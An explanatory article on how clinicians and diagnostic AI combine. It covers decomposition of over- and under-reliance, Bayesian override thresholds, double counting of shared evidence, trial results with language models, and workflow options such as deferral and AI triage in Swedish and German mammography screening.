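
In the example, the best score is 939. A clinician who always follows the AI gets 900, and the whole shortfall of 39 is reliance loss. Another clinician overrides in 65 disagreements, which is exactly the right number, but picks them at random. She makes 20 good overrides and 45 bad ones and ends up with 875. Her reliance level is perfect, and all 64 missing cases are discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the AI more or less wouldn't address the problem, which is that she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to win. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the best score and that of the better party alone, here 39, so that they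 can compare experiments.)

Without this distinction, counting errors can mislead. Suppose clinicians make 20 good overrides and 54 bad ones, leaving 866 correct answers. They would get 900 right if they never overrode the AI. But 80 of their 134 errors come from accepting a wrong answer and 54 from rejecting a right one, so a hospital that counted errors would conclude that over-reliance was the bigger problem and might tell its staff to be more sceptical. To avoid this mistake, Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, rather than as following it when it is wrong.

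Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments with online participants, none of them about medicine. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than both the AI and people working alone, but followed the AI more often than was ideal. The original researchers had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations didn't help. Guo and colleagues found that the excess reliance reduced performance very little, and that most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from seeing their answers as well as the AI's.

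The framework assumes that people form their own answer, look at the AI's and then choose between the two, so it doesn't cover a clinician who reaches a third diagnosis after reading the AI's reasoning. The best score is also hard to estimate. If every case is unique, as patients' records are, one can always find a pattern after the fact that separates the AI's errors perfectly. In the running example, this would raise the best score from 939 to 980 and make the clinicians' discrimination look worse than it is. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, and their conclusions held under a stricter one that groups similar cases together. For a hospital with a few hundred cases, the two estimates are likely to be far apart.

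### Broken legs, in odds

Feeling sure is a weak reason to override a more accurate system. Knowing a decisive fact that the system hasn't taken into account is a stronger one. In Meehl's broken-leg example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg, so it is sensible to override the equation. However, clinicians can come to see such exceptions everywhere, and most of what they notice about a patient is much less decisive than a broken leg.

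Odds make it possible to say how decisive a fact has to be. The strength of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. A finding present in 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the AI estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. A finding that the AI hasn't used must have a likelihood ratio above 19 to make the disease more likely than not. Few symptoms or signs have a ratio close to that. A finding with a ratio of 3 raises the risk only to 3/22, or about 14%.

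But clinicians seldom need to believe that a disease is more likely than not before acting on it. If a 10% risk is enough to justify a further test, the odds only have to reach 1 to 9, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 (19/9). The same modest finding can therefore easily justify another test even though it is far too weak to overturn the AI's diagnosis. If the AI had given 1% instead of 5%, a finding would need a ratio of 11 to justify the test and 99 to overturn the diagnosis.

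The calculation depends on the AI's 5% being calibrated for patients like this one. The likelihood ratio should also come from patients whose inputs to the AI are similar. If a finding usually occurs alongside information already in those inputs, a textbook ratio will overstate how much the finding adds.

### When the two mistakes don't cost the same

The 10% threshold is a judgment about harms. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. At a risk of p, treating is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. According to Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, the break-even risk is therefore:

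threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

A threshold of 10% means that B is nine times H. The same reasoning works for a test if B and H are the benefit and harm of testing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, set two thresholds for when a test is available. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only between the two.

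*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how to calculate the threshold. It scores how bad each outcome is, with 95 for a missed disease, 15 for a disease that is detected and treated, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly leaving a healthy patient alone. Intervening then has a benefit of 95 − 15 = 80 if the patient has the disease and a harm of 5 if they don't, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. If the AI puts a patient's risk at 5%, a finding with a likelihood ratio of just 1.2 would be enough to raise it above the threshold.

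When a test is cheap and a miss is dangerous, the threshold for testing can be very low. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests*, which concerns hip and knee replacements, considers thresholds from 0.1% to 1%. At 0.1%, a clinician accepts up to 999 unnecessary rounds of blood tests to find one patient who needs a transfusion. At 1%, the clinician accepts up to 99.

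Unequal harms change the override rule as well, because "wrong in more than half" is correct only when both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose clinicians send 100 patients for a scan although the AI has cleared them, and only 15 turn out to have the disease. If a missed disease is nine times as bad as an unneeded scan, and each unneeded scan counts as one unit of harm, the overrides prevented 15 × 9 = 135 units and caused 85, so the clinicians were right to order the scans. The same ratio means that clinicians are justified in cancelling a scan the AI recommended only if the risk of disease is below 10%, so the AI must be wrong in more than 90% of the scans they cancel.

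If the scanned patients were typical, a patient flagged by EchoNext had roughly 3 to 1 odds of having heart disease. If a 10% chance is enough to justify an ultrasound, a doctor needs enough evidence to lower those odds to 1 to 9 before dismissing the flag. That takes findings 27 times as common in flagged patients without heart disease as in flagged patients with it. In the supposed asthma case, EchoNext hadn't used the wildfire smoke or the clear chest X-ray, but it is hard to believe that they were anywhere near strong enough to justify dismissing the flag.

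Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the threshold formula fails when the "disease" is the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because it then counts the event twice. In that situation, they compare the patient's risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 1% of patients and halves the risk of a clot, and the two outcomes are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 2%. For a patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much as the clot, the threshold is 4%. Measuring the AI's accuracy cannot show how a patient weighs the two outcomes.

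### Evidence that the clinician and the AI share

A finding justifies adjusting the AI's risk estimate only if the AI didn't already use it. If it did, a clinician who multiplies the odds by the finding's likelihood ratio counts the finding twice. Suppose the notes include a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the AI used it in estimating a risk of 5%. The clinician arrives at 14% instead of the correct 5% and orders a test that the evidence doesn't justify.

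The same mistake makes agreement look more reassuring than it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agreement is strong evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they draw on separate evidence. If only one is consulted and flags the patient, the patient's risk is 6.5%. If both are consulted, the risk is 83.1% when both flag the patient and about 2% when only one does. But if the same shadow on an X-ray misled them both, the second flag adds very little, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be badly overconfident.

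Amin and colleagues call this mistake "correlation neglect" and build a model to find out when the mistake makes an AI's help worthless. In the model, the doctor and the AI each estimate the same quantity using clues from a common pool, all equally informative. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The doctor knows how good both estimates are and weights them accordingly, but treats them as if they were based on entirely separate clues.

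The outcome then depends on the overlap and on how many clues the AI has. The table gives the results when the doctor's clues carry as much weight as what everybody already knew about such patients. The second and third columns compare how many clues the AI and the doctor use.

| Overlap | The AI's help improves on the doctor alone | The AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | with any number of clues | above about 2.6 times the doctor's |
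| 50% | with any number of clues | above about 1.4 times |
| 67% | above about 0.7 times | above about 1.1 times |
| Over 75% | only once the AI alone would do better still | as soon as it has more than the doctor |

When the overlap is under half, even a weak AI helps the doctor, because most of what it contributes is new. Above half, a weak AI makes the doctor worse, because double counting does more harm than the little new information does good. Above three-quarters (the exact point depends on how much the doctor knows), the doctor with the AI is never the best option, so hospitals should use either the doctor alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

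Amin and colleagues conclude that AI, as it improves, always reaches a point where it does best without a doctor. This holds only if doctors keep double counting the evidence they share with the AI. In the same model, a doctor who allowed for this overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it, and would do better than the AI alone as long as she had some clue that it lacked. Training or better displays could therefore weaken the case for leaving the doctor out.

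The thresholds don't apply to a ward, because the model assumes errors that follow a bell curve and a penalty that grows with the square of their size. It also has the doctor blend two estimates, whereas a doctor making a yes-or-no decision has to choose. Nobody has yet measured the overlap for a clinical task, and Amin and colleagues leave that to future work. The MIRA counts can't be used to measure it, because shared evidence and hard cases would both produce shared errors.

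A hospital can roughly estimate how much a clinician's evidence overlaps with the AI's by listing the AI's inputs. If a clinician wants to override the AI because of a blood result on that list, the AI has probably already taken it into account. But if the reason is that the patient winced when he sat down, and nobody recorded it, the clinician should give that observation its full likelihood ratio.

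## Testing whether clinicians improve on a more accurate AI

Suppose a hospital runs a trial in which clinicians get 80% of cases right on their own and 86% right when they can see the AI's output. The clinicians do better with the AI, but the hospital also needs the AI's accuracy on its own to tell whether they improve on it. If the AI alone would get 84% right, clinicians and AI together are more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. If the AI alone would get 90% right, as in the running example, the hospital loses 40 correct answers in every 1,000 by having clinicians decide. A trial with only two arms (the groups being compared), clinicians with the AI and clinicians without it, can't distinguish between these situations.

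Adding an AI-only arm takes little work, because researchers only have to score the AI's own answers on the same cases, but many studies leave it out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 couldn't have shown that clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

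Some researchers think a trial needs only two arms, physicians with AI and physicians working alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this comparison is the one that matters in practice, partly because regulators require human oversight. It is a good way to decide whether to use the AI. But a hospital that keeps its doctors in charge should still want to know whether they are rejecting much of the AI's correct advice, because training or a better display might lead them to accept more of it.

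### Experiments up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Some involved doctors, but many involved students or online workers. To compare tests with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations (0.5 is usually considered medium).

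When humans were better than the AI, the human-AI combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it but still beat humans alone by 0.74. Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They point to three tasks that one research team ran with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on each. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

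This may well be part of the explanation, but the same pattern can appear without any difference in judgment. In the running example, with independent errors, suppose clinicians keep their own answer in 80% of the disagreements in which they are right and 40% of those in which they are wrong. They then get 8 fewer cases right than the AI would alone. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same habits lead to 12 more correct cases than the clinicians would get alone. The clinicians favour their own answers in both cases, which does less harm when they are more accurate than the AI.

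The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the review provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

A later review by Liu and colleagues covers 52 studies in healthcare. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Strong and colleagues report that the effects also depended on the clinicians' expertise and on how they worked with the AI.

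### Trials with language models

Physicians using a language model that clearly outperforms them have mostly done worse than the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

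Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Of the 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, 53 saw the model's suggestions after giving their own answer, and 44 had no AI. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. Clinicians without AI were right 37.2% of the time and clinicians with it 57.5%, but GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. The AI helped a great deal, and the clinicians still ended up about 20 points behind it. (The same paper summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians with AI scored 82% to 85%, against 90% for the AI alone.)

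Other trials are less informative because it isn't clear that the AI performed better than the clinicians. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians on management decisions, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by accident. Physicians with conventional resources scored 35.7%, physicians who also had GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

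Physicians using GPT-4 scored close to GPT-4 alone, but this is weak evidence that they caught up with it, because the AI's score came from only 25 answers, five to each of five cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points below the AI to 7 points above it, so the physicians could have done appreciably worse or better. GPT-4's lead over physicians without it wasn't statistically significant either. The graders gave credit for good points but didn't deduct for bad ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

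*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in conditions closer to a real appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In about half, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. (At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.) Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Doctors with the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

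The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to do harm on the easiest quarter, by 8 points. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers rated difficulty. They counted a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had got it wrong, but there were only about three such attempts per case. A case that three doctors happened to miss would look hard, and the next doctors would probably do better on it even without help.

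The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with the European certification needed to sell it for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on the preprint by Johannes Knitza and colleagues, who gave 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, three cases of rare disease. Physicians using the software put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those using their usual resources. Those using the software were faster, taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

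Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, which was better than the physicians' first answers (22%) but no better than physicians who had looked things up. Whether an AI is "more accurate than clinicians" can therefore depend on whether the clinicians are allowed to use a search engine. This software didn't raise accuracy in the trial, but we can't tell from that whether more accurate software would have.

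Knitza also worked on a trial with the opposite result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2025 preprint by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, students with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. They also outperformed the model working alone. These students spent over eight minutes on each case, while the physicians with Prof. Valmed spent about a minute and a half. The cases, participants and software also differed between the trials, so the extra time doesn't establish that the students did better because they checked the model's answers carefully. The result does show that complementarity with a language model is possible, even for people who do badly without it.

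### Seven sets of clinical readings

When a trial reports only average scores, readers can't tell which overrides raised or lowered them. Campagner and colleagues give the full counts for seven datasets. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
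| ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the ECG study, the AI was right on 588 of 840 readings. Clinicians corrected it on 71 readings and wrongly overrode it on 102. On one more, they got the right answer after both they and the AI had been wrong. Clinicians using the AI therefore got 588 + 71 − 102 + 1 = 558 readings right, 30 fewer than if they had always copied it.

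The endoscopists who looked for colorectal lesions were more accurate than their AI to begin with. They switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 827 times and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 540 times. These changes raised their accuracy from 77% to 80%, higher than either they or the AI scored alone.

This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. In all four datasets where the AI was better than the clinicians, clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the three where the clinicians were better, the combination outperformed both the AI alone and the clinicians alone, though the clinicians' lead on spinal X-rays was tiny.

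The counts also help show whether better clinicians are better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. ECG readers kept their answer in 86% of the disagreements in which they were right and 59% of those in which they were wrong. They were thus about 1.5 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, but they needed a ratio of 2.1 to match the AI's accuracy. Clinicians grading ulcerative colitis chose less well, with a ratio of about 1.2, but they needed only 0.8 because they were right in most of their disagreements with the AI. The colorectal endoscopists had a ratio of 2.7, which would have been enough to beat the AI even if they had been right in as few of their disagreements as the ECG readers were. So the ulcerative colitis team succeeded because its clinicians were already ahead of the AI, while the colorectal team's clinicians were ahead and also chose well.

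Researchers simulated the AI's advice in the ECG and MRI studies and in three of the endoscopy studies. Campagner and colleagues describe the X-ray AI as real, but Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini say in *Calibrating Reliance* that it was also simulated, with an accuracy of 78%. Only the colorectal system is undisputedly real. A simulated AI might make mistakes that no working system would make, and these could be easier to catch. Or its mistakes might follow no pattern, so clinicians couldn't learn where it tends to fail.

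The number of readings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the ECG study, 21 people read the same 20 recordings, so a few misleading ones could account for many of the bad overrides.

### Why teams fall short

On a yes-or-no question, a clinician working with an AI does worse than the AI alone only when the clinician ignores correct advice or, much more rarely, abandons an answer that both had right. Over-reliance can't explain the gap, because a clinician who copies the AI's mistake does as well as the AI.

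In the four datasets where the AI was better, clinicians ignored right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Clinicians who started out wrong received right advice 2,016 times and ignored it 1,339 times (66%). Those who started out right received wrong advice 1,188 times and accepted it 169 times (14%). Cabitza and colleagues, who analysed six of the seven datasets, also concluded that neglecting good advice was the bigger problem. Clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time when the AI contradicted them.

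Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. This explanation doesn't fit their own counts very well. In the three datasets where clinicians and AI together did better than either alone, clinicians kept a right answer against wrong advice 69% of the time. In the four where the team fell short, they did so 86% of the time. Clinicians in those four datasets were willing to contradict the AI, but the AI was right most of the times they did.

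The kidney trial points to the same cause with a real and much more capable model. In 178 answers, the clinician started out wrong and GPT-5 was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, even though the right diagnosis was in front of them. Only one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a wrong suggestion. (Those 69 seem to be all the answers that started out right, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the figure probably understates the danger of wrong advice.)

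In that trial, clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, or clinicians in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If they did try less hard, a hospital that uses first answers to measure its clinicians' unaided accuracy will underestimate it.

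Wrong advice did more damage in other trials, although the raw figures can overstate it. In the Spanish trial, when the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. The assistant also ran in the comparison consultations, where doctors couldn't see its suggestions, and they still matched the wrong ones in 19 of 47, or 40%. Many of the doctors who saw a wrong suggestion would therefore have made the same mistake without it. Seeing the suggestion likely explains the 17-point difference, but so could chance.

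Correct suggestions influenced doctors about as much as wrong ones did. Doctors matched them in 73 of 89 consultations when they could see them and in 47 of 73 when they couldn't, a difference of 18 percentage points. If these rough figures are correct, the doctors hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, and they gained because the assistant was right more often than wrong. In the ALLIANCE trial, Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Most of those physicians were working outside their specialty, which may have made them more willing to accept the software's suggestions.

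Double counting of shared evidence is much harder to detect. If the clinician and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis, counting the evidence twice usually doesn't change the final answer. It does change how sure the clinician feels, and perhaps whether they order another test. Physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% when they used Prof. Valmed, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. Double counting could produce that, but so could trusting the software too much. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary how much evidence the clinician and the AI share, and none of these trials did.

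Some of the gap may come from how clinicians prompt the AI rather than how they judge its advice. In the management trial (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*), physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4 after basic instruction, and only about a quarter of them used such models weekly. For the AI-alone arm, the researchers refined a prompt and pasted in the whole case with its questions. A physician who asks a vague question may never see the answer that gave the AI its score. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that poor prompting was also one of the explanations proposed for the earlier diagnostic trial's results, though that trial didn't test any of them. A hospital's own trial should therefore save what the AI showed each clinician and score that as well.

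### Written cases, older models and other outcomes

The most obvious objection is that clinicians don't treat written cases, in which someone has already chosen the relevant facts. Choosing those facts is much of what a doctor is good at. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of language models in medicine that found they beat humans in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. In an ordinary clinic, therefore, the AI may not be more accurate than the clinician, and teams have a much better record when it isn't.

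Spoken consultations only partly answer this objection, because the patients were still simulated. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits with real patients, in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. But the clinicians could see the list when they chose, and the visits had no independent standard for the right diagnosis, so the figure measures how often they agreed with the AI, not how often either was right.

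The evidence is also limited by the age of the models. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments mostly predate clinical use of language models, and both of Goh and colleagues' trials used GPT-4. The o1 preview scored 89% on what appear to be the same five management cases, so physicians who matched GPT-4 would have had to double their score to match o1 preview. The kidney trial is the best evidence on whether a stronger model solves the problem. Its clinicians gained far more than those in the GPT-4 trials but stayed well behind the AI. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 as well.

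Hospitals care about more than accuracy. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning, but only four judged effectiveness by patient outcomes. Among the newer trials, the management study assessed potential harm. Graders rated 4.2% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 as highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% from physicians without it. The share with a medium likelihood of harm was lower with GPT-4 (8.5% compared with 11.4%), so there was no clear difference overall.

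The effect on time varied. GPT-4 added about two minutes to each management case, and the Spanish assistant made consultations 11% longer, while Prof. Valmed cut the time per case by more than half. A hospital could reasonably want software that saves nearly two minutes per case at the same accuracy, but it would have to monitor how doctors used that time. In the Prof. Valmed trial, about two-thirds of the physicians' leading diagnoses were still wrong, and the physicians had become more confident in them.

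## Deciding whether the clinician or the AI has the final say

In almost all experiments so far, clinicians saw the AI's answer and then decided every case themselves. A hospital can also have the AI read cases independently, sort them by how much attention they need, or decide only those where its confidence is high. Another option is to let the AI decide every case and have the hospital audit a sample afterwards. The best choice depends on the hospital's paired counts, and above all on whether anyone can identify the cases that the clinicians get right and the AI gets wrong.

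### Adviser or second reader

An AI adviser answers every case, and the clinician sees its answer before deciding. This suits a hospital with many cases that only the clinicians get right, provided they can tell which ones those are. The ECG readers in Campagner and colleagues' data couldn't identify those cases well enough to match the AI's accuracy. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, points out that the arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. When the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, the arrangement usually fails because they reject too much good advice.

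If the AI is a second reader, it and the clinician answer without seeing each other's answers. Their answer stands if they agree, and another clinician arbitrates if they don't. In the running example, with independent errors, they agree on 740 cases and are right on 720 of them. If the arbitrator is right on 80% of the other 260, or 208 cases, the total is 928. The AI alone would have got 180 of those 260 right, so arbitration improves on it only if the arbitrator is right more than 69% of the time. Disputed cases tend to be hard, and an arbitrator who is right on only 65% of them brings the total down to 889.

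This arrangement needs few cases in the table's "both wrong" cell, because nobody reviews a mistake that the clinician and the AI share. If their errors overlap as much as in the MIRA comparison, they share 53 mistakes instead of 20, and the arbitrator has to be right on 76% of the disputes.

It also takes 1,260 clinician readings for 1,000 cases, 26% more than when one doctor reads each case. It saves work in European breast screening programmes, where two radiologists already read each case. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* estimates that replacing the second radiologist with AI would raise the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%, but would still cut the total workload by 30% to 45%, depending on how long arbitration takes. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist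 plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more.

### Sorting cases in the Swedish mammography trial

An AI that sorts cases determines how much human attention each one gets, but clinicians still make every diagnosis. The best test of this is MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

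The program also advised the radiologists. They could see its score from the start, and at the end of their own reading they switched on marks showing suspicious areas. The researchers displayed the scores hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with the reading counts from the earlier paper.

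| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no loss of specificity. This is strong evidence that the arrangement is at least as good as two radiologists without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce it.

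The gain in sensitivity is a little hard to interpret because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, when two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had about the same number. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, a drop that chance could explain. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years after screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding slow-growing cancers early can help patients a great deal, but it raises sensitivity whether or not it helps them.

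The saving in radiologists' time may also be smaller than 44%. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that Norwegian breast radiologists spend about 9% of their working time on reading screening images. Cutting that by 44% would free about 4% of their time.

MASAI had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the program. The program flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the instructions were to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists' final say is important. Recalling everyone flagged would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they recalled, but nobody can judge those 400 decisions without knowing how many of the women had cancer.

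Sorting is a good choice when clinicians are about as accurate as the AI and short of time. It helps less when the AI is clearly more accurate than the clinicians. In the running example, clinicians reading the easiest 800 cases without advice would get 640 right, and the AI would get 768.

### Deferral

With deferral, the AI decides those 800 cases and passes the others to a clinician. To tell whether this helps, a hospital has to split its results by how sure the AI was.

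| | Cases | AI right | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sure | 800 | 768 (96%) | 640 (80%) |
| AI unsure | 200 | 132 (66%) | 160 (80%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

If the AI decides the 800 cases and clinicians decide the 200, together they get 768 + 160 = 928 right, or 92.8%. That is 28 more than the AI gets right alone, and clinicians read only a fifth of the cases. Clinicians are also more accurate than the AI on those 200. When that is true, clinicians with AI advice have usually been more accurate than either alone, so it may be worth showing them the AI's answers on those cases.

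All of this depends on the AI's confidence scores being low for the cases that clinicians would handle better. Suppose the hospital lets the AI decide whenever its score is at least 90%, but the scores are too high, and 950 cases qualify instead of 800. The extra 150 are cases of the kind the AI gets right only 66% of the time, so it gets 768 + 99 = 867 right. The clinicians get 40 of the remaining 50 right, for a total of 907. If the scores are too low, clinicians are given cases that the AI would have handled better. If they decide 200 of the easy cases as well as the 200 hard ones, the total is 896, slightly worse than the AI alone.

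The AI's score must also separate easy cases from hard ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. An AI that is right 90% of the time and gives every case a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for easy and hard cases. If it keeps 800 cases at random, it gets 720 right and the clinician gets 160 of the rest right, for a total of 880.

Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for clinicians. If their errors overlap with the AI's as much as in the MIRA comparison, clinicians get about 142 of the 200 cases right instead of 160, and deferral gains 10 cases instead of 28. If they get fewer than 132 right, deferral does harm.

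For these reasons, a hospital should set the cut-off from its own paired results, not from what the score is supposed to mean. It should pass to its clinicians the cases in any range of scores where they were more accurate than the AI. It can also pass them a whole group of patients, such as the over-85s in the earlier example, in case the AI gives wrong answers for that group with high confidence. The hospital should then check the cut-off regularly. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, the live cases differed from those used to set the cut-off, which needed recalibrating (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

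German radiologists have used software built for this kind of arrangement, although they still read every image. The software tags mammograms that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and it alerts radiologists when they clear an image it rates as highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 460,000 women and reports 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls.

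Their data also suggest what would happen if nobody read the images tagged as normal. Radiologists in the AI group had to read all 154,891 of these images. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, which is about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer. The researchers estimate that if those images had been left unread, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

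This is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for images it had tagged as normal, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. The company that makes the software is among the paper's listed affiliations. It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many cancers the software and the radiologists both missed.

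### AI alone, with an audit

The AI can decide every case, with clinicians checking only a sample afterwards. This makes sense when clinicians are almost never right where the AI is wrong, because their review would then correct almost none of its errors. It also makes sense when clinicians are sometimes right where the AI is wrong, but nobody can tell which cases those are.

In ScreenTrustCAD, AI reading alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (2% fewer, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more). Two radiologists still discussed the cases it flagged, so it had the final say only when it cleared someone. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a debate in which a chest radiologist compared autonomous reading to an automated blood count, which no pathologist rechecks. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford first wanted consistent results across all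 findings, clear legal rules and zero hallucination, though zero is a strange standard given that radiologists also make mistakes.

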